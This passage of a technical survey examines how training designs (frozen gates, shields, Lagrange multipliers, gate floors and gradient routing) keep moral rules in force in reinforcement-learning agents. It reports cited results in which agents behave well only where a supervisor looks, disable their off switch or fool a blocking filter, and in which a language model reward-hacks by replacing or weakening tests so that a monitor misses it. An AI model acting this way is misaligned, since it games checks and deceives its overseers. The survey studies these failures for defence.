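A test set made up only of permitted cases can't show whether a rule has been suppressed. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) explains why, using the example of a robot that sends a camera stream. If the resident has consented in every test, a system that checks for consent and one that ignores it can behave identically, so no statistic from those tests can distinguish them. The auditor also has to test the same request without consent.

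An auditor can build pairs even though binding states are rare, but may not think of the situations in which the gate fails. For pairs that change the justification, someone must also decide which exception is justified. This is easy for a closed playground. But when the robot has to choose between the person on the bridge and the person in the water, two auditors could disagree about the label and reach opposite verdicts on the same gate.

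## Which training designs keep the rule in force where it binds?

Even if the delivery company has written the exceptions it considers justified into the rule module, it still has to stop training from lowering the gate weight in the states where the rule binds. Training lowers the weight there because task reward trains the gate, a violation reduces that reward little or not at all, and the agent sometimes tries the forbidden action. A designer can remove any of these causes, but task reward still trains the rest of the system, which may learn another way to earn the same 3 points.

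### Cutting the gate off from task reward

Designers can set the gate weight and freeze it, or train the gate on something other than task reward, such as cases that people have labelled. Either way, the gradient from task reward no longer changes the weight. But the gate then can't learn an exception that nobody labelled.

A frozen weight doesn't always keep the rule in force. If the gate chooses between two policies, a weight of 0.9 gives the rule module control in 90% of binding cases, whatever the learned module proposes. If the gate averages two sets of scores, the learned module can outvote the rule. Say the weight is frozen at 0.5, the rule module scores the forbidden action −10 and the permitted one 0, and the learned module scores the forbidden action 4 points higher than the permitted one. In the blend, the forbidden action trails by 3 points:

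$$0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 10 = -3$$

If further training raises the learned module's margin from 4 points to 12, the forbidden action leads by 1 point ($0.5 \times 12 - 0.5 \times 10$). The system then breaks the rule every time, even though the gate weight is still 0.5. For a gate weight $g$, the rule holds as long as the margin stays below $10g/(1-g)$, which is 10 points at a weight of 0.5 and 90 points at 0.9, and it holds at any margin only when the weight is 1.

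How far the margin can grow depends on what the scores are trained to do. If they estimate task reward, the margin grows when the learned module learns how much reward the forbidden action earns, or when that reward increases, and it stops at the true difference. But some systems train the scores only to make the final choice earn more reward, and those scores have no natural ceiling. If crossing earns more than the road, a margin of 12 brings in the extra reward and a margin of 9 doesn't, so training favours the larger margin. A designer who averages scores should therefore limit their range as well as freeze the gate.

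Human corrections are another possible training signal. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose supervisor presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. In one simulated task, the supervisor stops a lander that descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. A delivery robot trained the same way could avoid stops by never leaving the depot.

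Pronovost and colleagues add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that has already learned something about the task, and with this penalty their lander landed. The drawback for a moral rule is that the agent has no incentive to depart from the earlier policy where the supervisor never presses stop. If that policy crossed playgrounds nobody was watching, the new one would probably cross them too.

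### How a learner reacts to being overruled

A gate that task reward can't change still overrules a learned module that task reward does change. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what an agent learns in this position. They add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that the system carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's own policy is $\pi$. A frozen gate between two policies is a function of this kind:

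$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = g(s)\,\pi_{\text{rule}}(a \mid s) + (1-g(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The result depends on the training objective. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that score well, so they maximise the reward the agent gets with the overruling included. Training therefore favours policies that steer towards states where the overruling is weaker, or that avoid triggering it at all. For example, if low sun in the camera made the frozen gate return 0.1 instead of 0.9 when the robot comes from the west, training would favour arriving from the west.

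Q-learning gives the agent neither incentive. It learns a value for each action from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The reward is credited to the action that the system really carried out, and the maximum assumes that the agent will choose freely from then on. Since $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equation, the agent learns the policy that would be best if nothing ever overruled it.

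A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, so the overruling again drops out of the calculation. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the system carried out, so the agent learns to avoid states where it will be overruled later, but not to disguise what it is doing now.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that the agent can do either in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 point in either. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The table also shows what the algorithms learned in a small gridworld where the agent could disable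 its own off switch.

| Algorithm | Where it works | In the simulation | In reality | Points earned | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 | Yes |

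For each algorithm, all 100 training runs on the first task ended with the same policy. Evolution strategies learned to behave well only where the supervisor looked. None of the algorithms learned to complete the task honestly in both places, which would have earned 2 points. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

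The way Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore a supervisor is a fault in other settings. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Both algorithms drank it because they ignore random moves in the same way. The proofs also assume that the system repeatedly takes every action in every state. A gate that always blocks the playground violates this assumption, because it never lets the robot learn what a crossing earns.

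These were small problems with a separate stored value for each state and action, but the danger also arises elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its actions.

### Forbidding the action outright

A shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or replaces them afterwards. It has no weight that training could lower, and because it prevents crossings, the agent never earns the 3 extra points for one.

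*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent with a shield that stops it from pushing people off a bridge. In one test, the map has two bridges, and a stationary person stands on the one on the shortest route. A task network trained without the shield learned to go straight through the person. When the shield was then switched on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and never delivered the package in 1,000 episodes. A network trained with the shield on learned to use the other bridge, delivered the package in all 1,000 episodes and pushed nobody.

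The second network also adapted to being overruled, but only by learning the permitted route, because nothing on the map could weaken the shield. A learner that ignored the overruling would have been useless here, since it would have kept trying the blocked bridge, as Q-learning kept trying the exploit. Adaptation is therefore desirable as long as the agent cannot switch off or deceive the shield. In Pac-Man, Neufeld's filter also reduced the agent's score far less when the agent had learned to play with the rule in mind.

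A shield blocks only what its builders encoded. In the bridge world, a trained network estimates the risk of each move, and its training penalised the agent only for pushing someone. The shield therefore blocked moves onto a square where a person was standing and permitted all other moves on the bridge. The program that served as moral judge had a stricter rule that the agent should not enter or move along the bridge while anyone was on it. The agent regularly broke that rule, although its reasoning about its duties agreed with the judge's.

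Engineers can instead calculate the risk from a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a program that does this. The designer supplies a model containing only the features that matter for safety, together with a list of unsafe states. Let $V(s')$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. The risk of an action is then

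$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

and the shield permits the action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. The program calculates all the risks once, before training begins.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in two gridworlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Agents shielded with a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 earned high reward early in training and rarely slipped into the lava, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping in. In the second, an opponent patrols a fixed route and can catch the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

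In both worlds, however, the agent also lost a point for breaking the rule, so reward and shield mostly favoured the same behaviour. The results show that a shield prevents harm during exploration and can speed up learning. The blocked bridge is better evidence for a binding rule because the forbidden route was shorter, but it was a single test in a very small world.

Shields take a lot of work to build because somebody has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer's program lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because it applies to each action separately. Suppose driving close past a ball game has a 1% chance of hitting a child, and the robot is safe again afterwards. A threshold of 0.01 permits this every time, and over 100 such trips the chance of at least one collision is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

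### Raising the penalty until violations stop

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed a limit. Adjusting it requires only a count of violations, not a model of the environment. Tessler and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning as reward constrained policy optimisation. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that this method enforces its limit only on average.

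An average can hide a rule that has stopped working in one place. Say that 5% of the robot's trips pass a playground where crossing saves 6 minutes, that another 25% pass one where it saves 3, and that the company permits 0.05 violations per trip. With one multiplier for all places, a penalty of 4 points ends the crossings at the second playground and none of those at the first. The robot now commits exactly 0.05 violations per trip, so the multiplier stops rising, and the robot still drives through the first playground on every trip that passes it. (Load balancing failed for the same reason, because it too measured a total.)

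Bohez and colleagues apply the limit in each state and use a neural network to calculate a separate multiplier for each one. The multiplier rises where violations happen, which is the reverse of rule suppression. The method relies on the assumption that similar states need similar multipliers, so a penalty learned at one playground would probably carry over to a similar-looking school yard.

Most of the experiments applied the constraint to task performance instead of to a rule. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, it swung between walking too slowly and too fast during training. With a multiplier for each state, it stayed closer to the target and used slightly less power. The final policies exceeded the target by 0.05 metres per second on average and used 143 watts. With the best fixed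 penalty on power, the robot exceeded the target by 0.13 metres per second and used 251 watts, and tripling that penalty made it stand still.

One experiment on a real robot arm used a requirement that is closer to a rule. The arm had to move a cube past obstacles to a target while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Nobody had to choose how heavily to penalize hiding the cube. Training first raised visibility, and the arm made little progress toward the target until it met the 95% minimum. It learned to follow the outline of the obstacles and to turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera.

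The clearest figures for language models come from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They added multipliers to GRPO, the training method Shen used, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a simulated car. The limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on drivable ground and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1 on difficult real road scenes. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks any of the driving rules.

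| Training | Stays on drivable ground | No at-fault collision | Progress along the route | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights, chosen by hand | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Reward of zero for any violation | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Multipliers, signals combined first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
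| Multipliers, signals standardised first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed equal weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often than before training, even though the reward included staying on the road. With hand-chosen weights, staying on drivable ground had 80% of the total weight, yet the car still left the road slightly more often than before training. The multipliers raised compliance well above the starting level but reduced progress somewhat.

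Withholding all reward after a violation worked less well than a multiplier. If every attempt at a scene breaks some rule, all of them earn zero, and training gets no signal to favor small violations over large ones. Girgis and colleagues attribute the weak result to this loss of signal.

The last two rows differ only in whether the program adds up the weighted signals before or after dividing by the spread of scores within a group of attempts. If it adds first, each signal's influence depends on its weight times its spread. Suppose one attempt in a hundred breaks a rule, which gives the violations a standard deviation of about 0.1, while task reward has a standard deviation of 1. A rule with a weight of 0.9 then has an influence of about 0.09, and a task with a weight of 0.1 has an influence of 0.1. Standardising each signal before adding them restores the intended proportions of 0.9 to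 0.1.

In the driving experiment that combined the signals first, the multiplier for staying on drivable ground rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero. Yet the car never reached the required level, and its progress score kept rising, then fell only slowly. Someone who inspected only the weights would have concluded that training was enforcing the rule strictly.

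Even the best version missed its limits. It scored 0.928 for drivable ground, where the designers had asked for 0.99, and 0.830 in synthetic scenes that tested whether the car could correct its mistakes. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data. This happened with the walking robot, which Bohez and colleagues trained for speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. When they asked for 0.6, it fell short of the target and its power use rose from 361 to 774 watts.

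Multipliers can also reach compromises that no fixed penalty can. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the task loss is $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and $\sin x$ must stay below some level between 0 and 1. With a fixed penalty on $\sin x$, the best $x$ is $\pi/2$ if the penalty weight is below 1, which ignores the constraint, and 0 if it is above 1, which gives up all the task performance. A well-damped multiplier settled at the point where $\sin x$ equals the permitted level. The fixed penalty's jump between extremes resembles the Pac-Man gate's, where a tiny change in $\lambda$ took the agent from eating many ghosts to eating almost none.

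A stated limit also helps hold developers accountable. Ramirez and colleagues argue that raising the number of permitted violations visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning.

### Setting a minimum gate weight

A designer who wants to keep a trainable gate could stop its weight from falling below some floor $f$:

$$g(s) = f + (1-f)\,\text{sigmoid}(h(s))$$

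These results are calculated rather than measured. Task reward still lowers $h$ in states where the rule binds, so the rule's weight falls to the floor and stays there. If the gate chooses between modules, a floor of 0.2 means that the rule module is chosen in 20% of these cases and the system breaks the rule in the other 80%. Reducing violations to 5% would require a floor of 0.95, and the gate could then vary only between 0.95 and 1.

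A floor works differently in a gate that averages scores. If the rule module gives a violation −10 and the learned module favors it by 4 points, a floor of 0.2 on the rule module's weight fails every time, because $0.8 \times 4$ is more than $0.2 \times 10$. A floor of 0.3 succeeds every time. If the gate instead scales a penalty of 10 points, a floor of 0.2 guarantees a penalty of 2, which doesn't deter a violation worth 4, while a floor of 0.5 guarantees 5. In both designs, the floor only has to be high enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain from the violation, but the designer has to know how large that gain can become.

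A floor can be more effective against a violation that takes several steps. In the earlier example of a crossing that took three decisions, completing it earned 16 points, turning back 12 and the road 13. If the gate weight is at the floor for the second and third decisions, entering the playground is worth

$$12 + 4(1-f)^2$$

points. With a floor of 0.2 this is 14.56, so the robot still earns more by entering. With a floor of 0.6 it is 12.64, less than the road, and training now raises the rule's weight at the entrance towards 1. Any floor above 0.5 has this effect, because the robot would have to turn back too often for the attempt to pay.

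### Choosing where the violation is learned

A different approach lets the model learn the violation and then deletes what it learned. Gradient routing controls which of a model's parameters each training example can change. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking in a method called GRAFT.

Developers freeze a language model and add two small sets of new parameters, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters. A monitor marks some of the model's attempts as violations. Marked attempts change only the forget adapter, with double strength, and all other attempts change both. After training, the developers remove the forget adapter. In most versions, some extra training with the retain adapter alone prepares the model to work without the forget adapter.

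In this main training, the monitor never changes an attempt's reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding a violation from it. Penalizing the kinds of violation the monitor catches would instead make any kind it misses the best remaining way to earn reward.

Ward and colleagues demonstrate this with an 8-billion-parameter model that must combine given numbers into a formula that produces a given result. The model returns both its solution and the function that tests it, so it can cheat by replacing the test, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first method.

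Without a countermeasure, the model replaced the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalised the attempts that the monitor caught, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the number check in about 26% of attempts, so the monitor would have reported no cheating. With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts, but after the researchers removed the forget adapter, it rarely cheated by any method. Its success rate on a version of the task that allowed no cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

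The routing itself mattered, since the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts when both adapters had trained on every attempt and the researchers then removed one. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt asked the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while the version trained without routing cheated on about 80% of them. The researchers trained each model only once in this experiment.

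Nobody yet knows exactly why the method also removes cheating that the monitor can't detect. In the number task, this is probably partly because the model was already earning full reward by replacing the test, so other methods couldn't earn it more. That can't explain the programming result, because the recorded attempts were fixed in advance. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter may learn something general about cheating and so absorb the undetected kinds too, but they call their evidence for this weak.

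The method fails if the forget adapter learns nothing that the detected and undetected violations share, because the undetected ones then remain after it is removed. It can also fail if the complete model comes to cheat in every attempt, because it then never practises the real task. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost with it. In two of six tests with a much smaller model, leaving out the extra training of the retain adapter reduced success to almost zero. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

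A gate over moral rules could use the same idea. Trips on which the robot crossed a playground would change only a removable part of the gate, and the rest would keep the weight it gives the rule on playgrounds. No one has tested this. It would also require the robot to break the rule many times during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### What each design depends on

Several of these designs fail when violations can't be measured. For example, if a rule forbids frightening children but the robot's sensors can't tell a frightened child from a calm one, a shield has no state to mark as unsafe, a multiplier stays at zero, and a monitor has nothing to route. Frozen gates and floors don't require counting violations during training, but they protect the rule only if the rule module can recognise the forbidden action.

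| Design | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen, or trained on labelled cases | A sound weight before the freeze, and limited scores if the gate averages them | A growing score margin, or a learner that seeks out states with a low weight |
| Shield | A way to estimate the risk of each action, and a task network that trains with the shield on | Harms missing from the risk estimate, many small permitted risks, or an agent that can disable the shield |
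| Lagrange multipliers | A limit and a reliable count of violations, preferably for each place | Unmeasured violations, an average limit that permits many violations in one place, or conditions unlike those in training |
| Minimum gate weight | A floor close to 1 if the gate picks a module, or one that outweighs the gain if it blends scores or scales a penalty | A low floor, or a gain that grows after the designer has set the floor |
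| Gradient routing | A monitor that catches some violations, and a place to train where violations do no harm | Undetected violations that have too little in common with the detected ones |
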